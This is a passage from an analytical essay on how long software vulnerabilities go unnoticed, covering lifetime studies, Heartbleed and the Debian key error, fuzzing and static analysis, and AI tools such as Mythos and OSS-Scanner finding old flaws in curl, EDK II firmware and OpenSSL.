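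Li and Paxson deliberately calculated a minimum lifetime for each vulnerability. They looked up only the lines that a fix had removed or replaced, and took the most recent date as the flaw's origin. In the example of the January 2020 fix, they would have chosen the line from 2018 and calculated a lifetime of two years, even if the flaw dated from 2012. They had to leave out the 23 percent of fixes that only added lines. For 6.5 percent of the CVEs, their method gave a lifetime of less than ten days, but when they checked these by hand, they found that the flaws were older.

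When Alexopoulos and colleagues applied this method to the CVEs with known origins, it underestimated their lifetimes by an average of 347 days. Estimates also depend on which projects are included and how the lifetimes are averaged. Most of Li and Paxson's projects had only one CVE, and in their median of project medians, a small website add-on counts as much as Linux.

In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues studied 3,663 CVEs in 1,096 projects and also found shorter lifetimes, with a median of 511 days and a mean of 948. Their explanation of how vulnerabilities arise differs in that 61 percent came from more than one change. For example, one programmer might add a function that doesn't check its input, and another might later pass it data from outside. When more than one change contributed, the first came an average of 1,520 days before the last.

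Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from when they start counting. Iannone and colleagues counted from the last contributing change, when the vulnerability was complete, while Alexopoulos and colleagues count from the first. If Iannone's team had also counted from the first, their mean would have been roughly 1,870 days instead of 948. The 1,870-day figure is probably too high, because when they checked a sample by hand, only 68 percent of the changes their program had identified had really contributed to the vulnerability.

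In the study, developers changed the affected files a median of nine times while the vulnerability was there. In the web server CivetWeb, developers changed one file 1,692 times before somebody fixed a flaw in it by correcting two comparisons. Each change gave people a reason to open the file, but the file had over 19,000 lines, and a reviewer who looked only at the diff would seldom have seen the two faulty comparisons.

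### Recent figures for Linux and curl

Linux developers often add a "Fixes" tag to a bug fix, which names the change that introduced the bug. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used these tags to collect 125,183 bugs from 2005 to the start of 2026. The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years, and 13.5 percent lasted more than five years.

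These lifetimes are much shorter than the 4.7 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for Linux vulnerabilities, but Qu counted bugs of every kind, and a CVE appears in only 158 of the records. Many ordinary bugs disrupt somebody's work, so people notice them sooner.

One of the oldest bugs in Qu's data went unfixed for 19 years. Linux counts how many parts of the system are using certain records so that it can delete a record when its count reaches zero. A change from August 2006 could make it count the same use twice, after which the count never returned to zero and the record stayed in memory. A single comparison would have prevented this, but the fix came only in August 2025. To reproduce the problem, a developer had to run a particular test repeatedly for about 20 minutes. The 2006 change was itself a bug fix, the kind of change in which Chromium OS reviewers had been better at catching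 vulnerabilities.

Newer Linux bugs seem to be found sooner. Qu's preferred measure, the share of bugs found within a year, rose from zero to 69 percent. The average lifetime also fell, from 9.9 years for bugs introduced in 2010 to 0.8 years for those introduced in 2022, but Qu points out that this comparison is unfair because a 2022 bug that takes ten years to find can't be in the data yet.

But that share has the same problem, because it covers only the bugs found so far and will fall as people discover more bugs from 2022. The zero for 2010 is also suspicious, because developers have almost certainly become more disciplined about adding the tags, as the news site LWN notes. Many bugs from 2010 that developers fixed quickly probably never got a tag, which would leave mostly long-lived bugs in the data. People may be getting faster at finding new bugs in Linux, but these figures can't show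 by how much.

The data for curl, a widely used program for transferring files over the internet, are smaller but more exact. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, searches the project's history by hand for the change that introduced each vulnerability. *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (Stenberg, 2024) gives a median lifetime of 2,583 days, or about seven years, for the 161 vulnerabilities known in December 2024. By July 2025 there were 167, and *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2025) gives a median of about six years and a mean of about eight. Twelve of them had lasted more than 20 years. In March 2026 Stenberg, posting as bagder, again put the average at eight years.

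Stenberg also counted the known vulnerabilities in each past release. The release from the end of 2013 had 87, most of which nobody knew about at the time. Recent releases have lower counts, but Stenberg expects these to rise for years as people find more flaws. By September 2026, curl's security fixes totaled 215, according to *25 years on Apple computers* (2026). The additional flaws were already in the code in July 2025, and missing from the lifetimes calculated then, unless developers introduced them after that.

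### Old flaws and automated testing

Automated tools such as fuzzers could shorten the lifetimes of vulnerabilities. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and monitors it for crashes and other errors. Open-source projects began to use modern fuzzers widely around 2016. Fuzzers are particularly good at exposing memory-handling mistakes. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzing to first uncover many old memory flaws in Linux, raising the average lifetime, and then to lower the average by catching new flaws early.

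Up to 2020, the lifetimes of memory flaws in Linux followed the same trend as those of other vulnerabilities, without a separate rise or fall. One reason may be that fuzzing a large system is never finished. A researcher reported a batch of flaws in the code for USB devices in 2017 and another in 2019. Other researchers later found more with a new technique. Two of the five oldest vulnerabilities with known origins were in USB code, and both had been there for more than 13 years when a fuzzer found them.

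A safeguard such as fuzzing can remove many flaws early without lowering the average lifetime, so this result doesn't mean that fuzzing failed. One fuzzer alone had led to fixes for more than 3,000 Linux bugs. Most of them never received a CVE, and developers fixed some before the next release. Like the defects that reviewers catch, these bugs are missing from the lifetime data.

### Why lifetimes are rising

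The average lifetime of the vulnerabilities that developers fixed rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that lifetimes clearly increased in Linux, Chromium and the Apache web server but fell slightly in Firefox.

There are two possible explanations for the rising average age of vulnerabilities when they are fixed. The optimistic one is that programmers now introduce fewer vulnerabilities than they fix. As new flaws become rarer, a larger share of fixes deals with old ones, which raises the average age. A prominent Linux developer suggested this in 2010, when new tools for searching source code were finding very old flaws. The pessimistic explanation is that programmers introduce vulnerabilities at least as fast as others fix them, and the average age rises only because the code is getting older.

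A small model shows how the second explanation works. Suppose that a project adds vulnerabilities at a constant rate and that people take $m$ years on average to find one, with the same chance of success every year. When the project is $T$ years old, the average age of the flaws they are finding is

$$m - \frac{T}{e^{T/m} - 1}$$

If $m$ is five years, this average is 2.1 years when the project is five years old, 3.4 years when it is ten and 4.6 years when it is twenty. The average rises because a young project can't contain old vulnerabilities, even though programmers have become no more careless and no worse at finding flaws. Between the tenth and twentieth years, it rises by about 44 days a year. The close match with the measured rise is luck, but an increase of that size doesn't require any change in the quality of the code.

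Alexopoulos and colleagues prefer the pessimistic explanation because the lifetimes of fixed vulnerabilities kept their exponential distribution, with many short ones and fewer long ones, even as lifetimes increased across the whole distribution. If programmers were introducing far fewer vulnerabilities, young ones should have become increasingly scarce among those being fixed.

This is a sensible test, but it could miss a recent improvement. The researchers compared fixes up to 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2020, so each group includes all the earlier ones. If programmers had started introducing fewer vulnerabilities in 2018, the older data would have hidden much of the effect.

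In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) writes that if tools become good enough to find nearly every flaw, they should soon run out of old ones, and the age of newly reported vulnerabilities should fall towards zero. This had not happened in curl by June 2026, when SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported a fix for a flaw from March 2001.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of all the code in several projects was higher than the average lifetime of the vulnerabilities. In Chromium the gap was growing. They suggest that the oldest parts of a program may gradually become free of vulnerabilities as people find the last ones.

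But people may also find few vulnerabilities in old code because few people look there. Alexopoulos and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because they don't think people search old code and even older code very differently. Qu's data suggest that attention does matter. Bugs in Linux's graphics processor code, which fuzzers test heavily, lasted 1.4 years on average. Bugs in its code for CAN bus, a network used in cars, lasted 4.2 years, probably because fewer people test it. When a flaw survives for 20 years in code like that, hardly anyone may have read the code.

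Old vulnerabilities also turn up in closely examined code. curl has had five external audits, and Stenberg (2026) writes in *A curl audit by Aisle* that few other projects have had as much scrutiny in recent years. People and AI systems search its code for vulnerabilities every day, and some of those they find are more than 20 years old.

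## Heartbleed: how one missing check passed review

Heartbleed, the best-known vulnerability in open-source software, was a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory. It lasted a little over two years, much less time than the old flaws in curl. OpenSSL's public records name the author and reviewer of the faulty code and preserve the change the reviewer approved, so the failed review can be examined closely.

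### A message that states its own length

A computer on an encrypted connection can check that the other computer is still there by sending a "heartbeat" message containing a short piece of data. The other computer sends the same data back. The message consists of one byte for its type, two bytes for the length of the data, the data itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding.

If someone sends the word "hello" and states a length of 5, the server copies five bytes into its reply. If an attacker sends "hello" but states a length of 65,535, the largest number that fits into two bytes, a server with the flaw copies 65,535 bytes. The first five are "hello", and the rest are whatever comes next in the server's memory, which could include other people's passwords or the private key the server uses to prove its identity. The attacker could repeat the request and collect up to 64 kilobytes each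 time.

In simplified form, the faulty code did this:

```c
void answer_heartbeat(char *message, int received) {
    int stated = read_two_bytes(message + 1);
    char *reply = allocate(1 + 2 + stated + 16);
    copy(reply + 3, message + 3, stated);
    send(reply);
}
```

Here `received` is the number of bytes that really arrived, and the function never uses it. The fix, in Henson's *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, compares the two lengths before copying anything:

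```c
if (1 + 2 + stated + 16 > received)
    return;
```

A valid "hello" message is 24 bytes long, which matches the sum 1 + 2 + 5 + 16, so the server answers it. The attacker's message is also 24 bytes long, but its sum is 65,554, so the server ignores it. The developers had to add the check in two places because OpenSSL had nearly identical functions for two versions of the encryption protocol.

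### From the first commit to the disclosure

Robin Seggelmann, a German developer, wrote the heartbeat code. Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's core developers, reviewed it. He added it to the project an hour before midnight on New Year's Eve 2011 (Henson, 2011, *Support for TLS/DTLS heartbeats*), although that time doesn't show when he read it. The code reached users with a new version of OpenSSL on 14 March 2012.

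Neel Mehta of Google discovered the flaw on 21 March 2014, according to the timeline in *The Matter of Heartbleed* by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues. Google repaired its own servers that day and told OpenSSL on 1 April. The next day, engineers at the Finnish security company Codenomicon found the same flaw independently. OpenSSL published the fix and a warning on 7 April, 828 days after Henson added the code.

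*How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) cites a report that Mehta's team found the flaw while reviewing source code, whereas Codenomicon found it with a new extension of its fuzzer. Human reviewers were therefore able to find Heartbleed at least once.

Durumeric and colleagues estimate that 24 to 55 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites were initially vulnerable, as were at least 44 of the top 100 sites. The range is wide because their scans began two days after the disclosure, when many sites had already installed the fix. For the upper figure, they assumed that a site had been vulnerable if it supported heartbeats and ran server software known to be affected. For the lower figure, they used earlier survey data on features introduced in the same version of OpenSSL. The internet research company Netcraft surveyed a different set of encrypted sites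 and found heartbeats enabled on 17.5 percent of them.

At first it was unclear whether attackers could obtain private keys through Heartbleed. The web company Cloudflare set up a vulnerable server as a challenge, and two people soon extracted its key. Durumeric and colleagues found no attacks before the disclosure in traffic recorded at four sites, which doesn't rule out attacks elsewhere. Attackers started trying to exploit the bug within a day of the announcement. Wheeler describes a breach at the American company Community Health Systems that began with Heartbleed and affected an estimated 4.5 million patients.

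Heartbleed did far more harm than most vulnerabilities, but it didn't stay in the code unusually long. Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL last 2,602 days on average. If Heartbleed had lasted that long, it would have remained in the code until February 2019.

### What the reviewer had to notice

The heartbeat change, *Support for TLS/DTLS heartbeats*, adds 151 lines to one file alone, most of them for receiving and sending the messages. But the evidence Henson needed was close together in the receiving function. That function read the stated length from the message and, a few lines later, passed the true length to an optional function for monitoring traffic, but it never compared the two.

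The code also looks careful. Its comments correctly explain how much memory the reply needs. The function that sends heartbeats even checks that the outgoing message isn't too long, but this check is useless because it adds two numbers that the code always sets to 18 and 16 and makes sure that the sum is no more than 16,381. Seggelmann didn't check the length given in an incoming heartbeat, which a stranger could choose. A reviewer who saw the check on outgoing messages may have found it reassuring.

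Ignorance doesn't explain the mistake. Seggelmann was first author on *RFC 6520* (2012), the heartbeat standard, which requires the receiver to discard a message if its stated length is too large. Henson, who maintained the library, could presumably have worked out the consequences of the missing check if he had suspected it. He probably looked at the code but suspected nothing, which is a failure at the second of the three steps in catching a defect.

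Most reviewers would have approved the code too. Only 21 percent of those in the vacation experiment noticed the unchecked negative number, and Chromium OS reviewers often missed unchecked input. A few days after the disclosure, Dettman's *Incorrect SSL heartbeat bounds checking (not exploitable)* discussed a report that another encryption library, GnuTLS, also checked heartbeat lengths incorrectly, though attackers could not exploit the mistake.

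Seggelmann and Henson returned to the faulty function before its release. In the original code, the line immediately after the dangerous copy wrote the reply's random padding to the wrong place in memory. Seggelmann submitted a correction, and Henson (2012) added it in *Fix padding bugs in Heartbeat support*, 16 days before the new version came out. The correction left the dangerous copy unchanged. People who reopen code to fix a known problem have a reason to concentrate on it, and may not read the surrounding lines afresh.

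Some people suspected that Seggelmann had inserted the flaw on purpose. In Grubb's *Man who introduced serious 'Heartbleed' security flaw denies he inserted it deliberately*, Seggelmann calls it a simple programming error, and there is no good reason to doubt him. But the code would look the same either way, so a reviewer who misses an honest mistake of this kind would also miss a deliberate one.

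### Open to everyone, read by few

Anyone could have read the heartbeat code during those two years. The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) suggests that only Seggelmann and Henson may have studied it before other companies built it into their products. This is a guess, because people can read open-source code without leaving a record, but the project certainly had few people to spare.

The Register counted four core OpenSSL developers, all volunteers. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had no full-time developers, although Wheeler says one person worked on it full-time. Almost 1,500 reported issues were still open. In June 2014, the project published a plan for its future that listed a lack of code review among its problems.

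Heartbleed is poor evidence against Raymond's claim that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow, though people often cite it as a refutation, because hardly anyone had read the code. If each reader had the same 21 percent chance of noticing the flaw as the reviewers in the vacation experiment, there would have been a 90 percent chance that at least one of ten independent readers noticed it. Heartbleed does refute the belief that software gets enough readers simply because it is public and important.

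OpenSSL was small enough to inspect in full. It had 429,699 lines, and at Fagan's pace of 150 lines an hour, an inspection team would have needed about 2,900 hours to go through it once, or a little more than a year and a half of full-time work for each member. Four volunteers could hardly do that alongside their other work. Any of the large companies that relied on OpenSSL could have paid for an inspection, but each could also use the library without one.

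### The Debian key error

An earlier error affected OpenSSL users even though it was not in the project's own code. In 2006, people at Debian, a widely used version of Linux, accidentally broke the random number generator in the copy of OpenSSL that Debian distributes.

A program needs unpredictable numbers to create an encryption key that attackers can't guess. Durumeric and colleagues explain that after the change, Debian systems could generate only a few hundred thousand different keys. An attacker could produce them all in advance and try each one. The keys looked and worked like normal ones, and nobody discovered the error until 2008.

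The Debian error lasted about as long as Heartbleed, but only people who read Debian's change to OpenSSL could have caught it, because the official version didn't contain the error. Those readers had to understand code that another project had written, and Walden mentions the complexity of that code as one of the causes. Even after the program was repaired, users had to replace every weak key it had made.

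### Why automated tools missed Heartbleed

Static analysis tools, which search source code for defects without running it, routinely checked for reads past the end of a piece of memory. Yet Miller, Kupsch and colleagues (2016) report in *Dealing with Code That Is Opaque to Static Analysis* that none of the tools they tried on the faulty code found Heartbleed. They knew of no other tool that had found it before its disclosure.

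To recognise the flaw, a tool has to mark data from the network as untrusted and follow it until the program uses it to decide how much to copy. In OpenSSL, that path ran through many functions and layers of indirect references. GrammaTech's *finding heartbleed with codesonar* reports that the company's tool missed the flaw, and attributes this to the complexity of these paths. The tool could follow data all the way from the network, but this option was normally off because it was too slow. The tool found Heartbleed when the option was turned on for the right section of code. Wheeler points out that people who already know where a flaw is don't need a tool to find it.

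Another tool, Coverity, had scanned OpenSSL since 2006. Walden found that OpenSSL's developers mentioned its results in their changes until January 2009 and not again until May 2014. But paying more attention to Coverity would not have exposed Heartbleed. The computer scientist John Regehr explains in *A New Development for Coverity and Heartbleed* that the tool missed the flaw even after its makers adjusted the settings.

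Within days of the disclosure, Coverity's engineers thought of a new way to spot untrusted data. Numbers often arrive from a network with their bytes in the reverse of the processor's order, so if a program reverses a number's bytes, the number probably came from outside. A prototype that treated all such numbers as untrusted found Heartbleed, along with other suspicious places in OpenSSL. Regehr was impressed but cautious, because the engineers still had to find out how many false alarms the new rule would cause.

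Wheeler found one possible exception. After Heartbleed was disclosed, a person at a government laboratory reported that CQual++, a free tool, detected it when commercial tools did not. The same person said CQual++ was somewhat difficult to run and interpret.

Ordinary fuzzers missed Heartbleed because they mainly detected crashes. A program often crashes when it writes past the end of a piece of memory, but it usually keeps running when it only reads past the end. A vulnerable server answered the malicious heartbeat and kept working normally.

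Address Sanitizer, available since 2012, makes a program stop as soon as it reads memory outside the permitted area. Hanno Böck combined it with a modern fuzzer and rediscovered Heartbleed, as he describes in *How Heartbleed could've been found* (2015). According to his slides, *Fix all the bugs*, this took about six hours, and another fuzzer later needed only five minutes. Böck didn't give the fuzzer any details of the flaw, but he knew there was one to find. The fuzzer he used was also little known in early 2014 and had trouble working with Address Sanitizer, according to Wheeler.

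An ordinary test could have caught Heartbleed too, if it had sent a heartbeat with a false length. Wheeler argues that most programmers mainly test whether software handles correct input properly, because that is what users complain about. Measuring how much of the code the tests run would not have revealed the missing check, because this only finds existing lines that no test has run. Laurie added a suitable test in *Merge branch 'mbland-heartbeat-test-1.0.2' into OpenSSL_1_0_2-stable*, but only after the disclosure.

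### What changed at OpenSSL

After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation and a group of technology companies started a fund for important open-source software. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit, and donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to 15 members. Walden found that the team also made the code easier to read by giving it a consistent style and removing about 11 percent of its statements, including code that supported obsolete systems.

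The people who examined OpenSSL after Heartbleed found many more vulnerabilities. Developers had recorded about four a year before Heartbleed, but recorded 91 from 2014 to 2016, or about 30 a year. Only five of the 91 were in code written after Heartbleed. The rest were already in the older code when its record looked fairly good, and AI systems have since found more old flaws in OpenSSL. Walden concludes that a low number of known vulnerabilities may mean only that few people are looking for them.

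The five vulnerabilities found in the new code are weak evidence of its quality, though Walden also regards the low number as a sign that OpenSSL became more secure. People had less than three years to find flaws in that code, and half of OpenSSL's known vulnerabilities lasted almost seven years or longer. Fixing the old flaws certainly helped. From 2017 to 2019, the project recorded about seven vulnerabilities a year, roughly the same rate as in the four years before Heartbleed, but they were less severe on average.

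The new review rules alone would probably not have prevented Heartbleed. From July 2014, a core team member had to review and approve every submission, but Henson was a core developer and had reviewed and approved the Heartbleed code. From 2017, two authorised developers had to approve each change. If each had a 21 percent chance of noticing the missing check, a second reviewer would have raised the chance of catching it to 38 percent.

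The improvements in testing were more promising. The number of unit tests, which check small parts of a program, rose from 42 at the time of Heartbleed to 152 in 2019, and the project began regular fuzzing. Of OpenSSL's 177 vulnerability reports up to 2019, 16 state how the vulnerability was found, and all 16 list fuzzing. The other 161 don't give a method, so this doesn't prove that fuzzing found more vulnerabilities than reading the code did.

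The audits found less. Auditors who examined OpenSSL in 2016 reported four potentially serious flaws and some minor ones, but only one entry in the project's list of vulnerabilities credits them. A second audit, published in 2019, focused on new and recently changed code. It found two flaws that could have let attackers disrupt a service, and the developers fixed both before the release.

OpenSSL eventually removed heartbeats from the version of the protocol that websites use, as Salz records in *Remove TLS heartbeat, disable DTLS heartbeat*. The underlying internet connection could already check that the other side was there. In an exchange that Tuexen (2015) quotes in *Patch fixing some heartbeat issues (vs latest git master)*, the OpenSSL developer Matt Caswell wrote that he had never heard a good argument for heartbeats in that version. Tuexen replied that the existing checks were too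 slow for some purposes. But few websites used heartbeats, and a reviewer who had asked in 2011 whether websites needed them might have kept Heartbleed off most sites without noticing the missing check.

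## Old flaws that AI systems found in code people had audited

The people who reread OpenSSL after Heartbleed found dozens of old flaws that earlier readers had missed. AI systems now check old code in many projects, and each old flaw they find is one that the reviewers and any later auditors missed. An AI system may draw on more knowledge of a protocol or library than the reviewers had, and it can go through code that hardly anyone wanted to read.

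### A wrong length in server firmware

A computer's firmware is the first software to run when the machine is switched on, and it loads the operating system. Most hardware makers build their firmware from EDK II, open-source code that the TianoCore project maintains. EDK II includes a driver for loading the operating system over a network, as company servers often do. From April 2008 until October 2026, the driver contained an error that let an attacker on the same network overwrite the firmware's memory while a machine was starting. TianoCore rated the error's severity at 9.5 out of 10.

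The error is in the handling of ICMP errors, which are messages that report a problem with delivering data over a network. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, explains that the driver copies each message into a field of 504 bytes. A message can consist of several pieces, so the driver copies them in a loop. In simplified form, the loop did this:

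```c
total = 0;
for (each piece of the message) {
    total = total + length(piece);
    if (total <= 504)
        copy(position, piece, length(piece));
    else
        copy(position, piece, total - 504);
    position = position + total;
}
```

Two calculations are wrong. If the message is too long, the loop should copy only what still fits, but `total - 504` is the amount that doesn't fit. After each piece, the position should move forward by that piece's length, but it moves by the total length of all the pieces so far.

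Suppose the field held only 10 bytes. The loop would correctly copy a six-byte message that came in one piece or in two pieces of three bytes. If the message came in three pieces of two bytes, the third piece would start six bytes into the field instead of four, leaving a gap. With a single piece of 25 bytes, the excess is 15, so the loop would write 15 bytes into the 10-byte field, and the last five would overwrite whatever was stored next. Ordinary messages are short, so they don't expose the problem.

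A reader can see this error without opening another file, unlike the inverted check in OpenVPN. Reviewers of Chromium OS had been fairly good at catching incorrect calculations like this. But the loop looks carefully written, because it compares the total with the size of the field and handles long messages separately. A reader who saw that someone had considered long messages may not have worked through an example by hand.

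### Who had read the loop

According to Faisal, Anthropic says maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had targeted it. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) adds that in November 2010 the error spread to the code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's basic protocol. But people can revise code without rereading all of it, as Heartbleed's author and reviewer apparently did.

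The security company Quarkslab came close to finding the faulty loop when it inspected EDK II's network package. It found nine vulnerabilities, known as PixieFail, which became public in January 2024. Two of them were in the same driver as the loop and also involved copying the wrong number of bytes. In one case, the driver reserved as much memory as an incoming message specified, but always copied 16 bytes into it. That mistake was a good reason to check the driver's other copying code.

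It is unclear from the findings whether the inspectors skipped the loop or read it and suspected nothing. All nine flaws affected IPv6, but a focus on IPv6 wouldn't have excluded the loop, whose error had been in the IPv6 code since 2010. Nine vulnerabilities are a lot for what Quarkslab called "a cursory inspection", which suggests that few people had read the package closely before.

The project was short of people too. The Hacker News reports that the network package had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and that TianoCore ranked it in February 2026 as its most urgent unmaintained package. In *CVE-2024-13745, EDK II*, Suhanov (2026) describes reporting several security problems in other parts of EDK II in December 2024. The discussion stopped after four weeks, and Suhanov knew of no fix 17 months after the report. However, the error in the loop was already 15 years old when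 the network package lost its maintainer, so the shortage explains only why the error remained after that.

Google's firmware security team found the error in May 2026 with a system built on its Gemini models. The system cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the code before an engineer sees the results. In early September, an unreleased Anthropic model found the same error from the source code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. By Faisal's account, the model analyzed what the loop would do with an abnormally large message. It also wrote a fix, which TianoCore refined and adopted in October. The fix could take months to reach the machines in use, according to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026).

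Both systems found this flaw, but capture-recapture can't estimate how many others they missed without the full list of what each one found. Faisal reports that Anthropic concluded from the overlap that other people with similar tools could have found the flaw too.

### Flaws in OpenBSD, PHP and OpenSSL

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that an AI model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their own code. It is tempting to conclude that the audits were poor, but a single old flaw is compatible with very good ones. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and five auditors read all of it, each with an independent 50 percent chance of finding any given flaw. On average, the number that all five miss is

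$$1{,}000 \times 0.5^5 \approx 31$$

The five audits together caught 97 percent of the flaws, but an AI system that found one of the remaining 31 would have found a flaw that all five had missed.

Sometimes a person has already noticed the problem. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, describes a set of PHP flaws, nicknamed php2shell, that leaked onto the forum Hacker News in October 2026, a day before their planned disclosure. A developer had reportedly noticed their root cause in 2024. If so, reading the code had at least partly worked, and the failure came afterwards. This would fit Charoenwet and colleagues' finding, from PHP's review records, that people often acknowledged a weakness without fixing it in the change under review.

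AI systems have also found old flaws in OpenSSL. A shortage of people reading the code explains these flaws less well than it explained Heartbleed, because the project had since gained paid developers, two audits and regular fuzzing.

Accounts of such finds are a biased sample, because a company has much more reason to announce that its model found a critical, decades-old flaw than that it searched a program and found nothing.

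### Repeated searches of curl

The file-transfer program curl is a better test, because its developers openly discuss the reports they receive, including the wrong ones. Several AI tools had searched it by the spring of 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, estimates that these tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and to perhaps a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

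The next system was Mythos, which Anthropic had at first withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Somebody with access used it to search about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent Stenberg the report in May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed with one and rated its severity as low. They classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected the other three, which were shortcomings already described in curl's documentation.

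The report also listed about twenty bugs that weren't labeled as vulnerabilities, and almost all were real. Stenberg still concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, since earlier AI tools had led to more fixes. He pointed out that those tools had an easier job because curl had more easy-to-find bugs when they searched it.

Later releases show that curl still had many vulnerabilities despite the short list. The project had published 188 vulnerabilities by the time of Stenberg's post in May. The total reached 215 with version 8.22.0, which fixed nine, so the project must have fixed 18 others in between. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the next version fixed 22 more. He rated one of the 22 high severity, a rating that only two of curl's published vulnerabilities had received since 2021.

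That makes 49 vulnerabilities in about five months, of which Mythos had reported one, or 2 percent. This figure may slightly understate its performance, because developers could have added some of the flaws after its search or already repaired others in the version it read. But vulnerabilities in curl usually last for years, so most of the 49 were probably in the code Mythos searched. One search by a strong AI system can evidently miss most of the vulnerabilities that people and other AI systems find soon afterwards.

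Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that by November 2026 curl's developers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. That is almost half as many as the 167 they had known of in July 2025, after 27 years of development. AI was involved in all of the hundreds of vulnerability reports the project received in the preceding few months, although people often directed the search and chose what to report.

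These searches find flaws that curl's other safeguards were less likely to expose. A memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities. Years of fuzzing had presumably already removed many mistakes of that kind. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg explains that AI tools can detect when code contradicts its own comments, breaks the rules of a protocol or misuses another library. Finding these flaws requires comparing the code with information from elsewhere, and Dunsmore's students often failed at this too.

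Stenberg had not seen an AI system report a new kind of vulnerability, only new examples of familiar mistakes. People who knew these kinds of mistake can't have missed them mainly through lack of knowledge. More likely, nobody had compared the right pieces of code, or nobody had looked at them with that mistake in mind.

Many of the flaws also matter little in practice. Users usually report a problem because it has disrupted their work, while AI systems tend to report problems that no user has encountered. Some of these require a sequence of unusual options that Stenberg thinks nobody is likely to use. Missing such a flaw did less harm than missing the error in EDK II, but a count of old flaws gives both the same weight.

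### How many AI reports were wrong

In November 2026 curl received its first results from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. OSS-Scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities. The table compares the curl developers' verdicts on these with their verdicts on the five that Mythos had reported.

| Search | Reported vulnerabilities | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Not defects |
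|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Of OSS-Scanner's 45 reports, 41 described a real problem, so 9 percent were false alarms in the ordinary sense. That is lower than the 22 percent that Siy and Votta found in human inspections, though the two kinds of review are hard to compare. But OSS-Scanner wrongly classified the problem as a vulnerability in 40 of the 45 reports, so its false alarm rate was 89 percent if those errors count.

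The second figure is partly due to stricter requirements that curl had recently adopted for calling something a vulnerability. Still, 80 percent of OSS-Scanner's reports turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with an average of about 43 percent for the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Stenberg considered the reports good but thought OSS-Scanner was far too quick to classify bugs as security risks. He says human reporters also have trouble telling ordinary bugs from vulnerabilities.

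Stenberg writes that curl used to receive many AI reports that were made up, but that these had almost disappeared since the spring of 2026. An assessment of AI reviewers from even a year earlier may therefore greatly overstate how often they now invent defects.

### Confirming a flaw after someone points it out

People had overlooked some of these flaws for decades, but they could usually confirm one soon after somebody showed them where it was. Curl's developers reached a first verdict on all 45 OSS-Scanner reports within weeks, alongside their other work. Many reports included a way to trigger the problem, so the developers could see it happen instead of relying on the explanation. Google's team confirmed the EDK II flaw by using it on a test machine to bypass Secure Boot, a feature meant to prevent unapproved software from starting.

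Checking a reported flaw was much easier than the task in the vacation experiment, where two thirds of the reviewers missed the negative-number flaw even with a general warning. A good report identifies the lines, names the mistake and demonstrates the result, so the person checking it doesn't have to search for the flaw. It also helps them work out what the code does, the step that instructions and checklists had hardly improved.

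The person checking a report still needs to know the program. One OSS-Scanner report recommended replacing correct code in curl with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability described in the report. Curl's developers recognised the mistake, but someone who knew the code less well might have accepted the change.

The record of confirmations may also look better than it should. Maintainers who don't understand a real flaw may reject the report, which then counts as a false alarm. A working demonstration makes this less likely, but it is harder to provide for a flaw that appears only on rare hardware or after a long sequence of events.

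Checking hundreds of reports is a lot of work, even when each check is easy. In July 2026 curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month because they were exhausted. From 26 October they asked people to submit less serious vulnerabilities publicly, partly so that outsiders could help assess them. When Stenberg wrote about OSS-Scanner's 45 reports, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing. AI proposed some of the fixes, but more often people had to work through a long report and write the fix themselves.

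### Why the finds don't give a catch rate

The number of confirmed old flaws is a lower bound on how many defects people missed. The true number may be much higher, because the AI systems miss flaws too.

To calculate a catch rate, one would also have to know how many flaws people caught. Suppose that curl's developers have stopped $C$ vulnerabilities before release over the years, and that $M$ others are known to have reached users. The share they stopped is at most

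$$\frac{C}{C+M}$$

By October 2026, $M$ was 237, so the developers stopped at most 81 percent of the vulnerabilities if $C$ is 1,000 and at most 30 percent if $C$ is 100. With the 167 vulnerabilities known in July 2025, those limits would have been 86 and 37 percent. The new finds lower both limits but don't help determine which value of $C$ is closer to the truth. The developers would have to estimate $C$ from their own review and test records, and many of the flaws they stopped may never have been labeled as vulnerabilities.

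## How people review code written by AI

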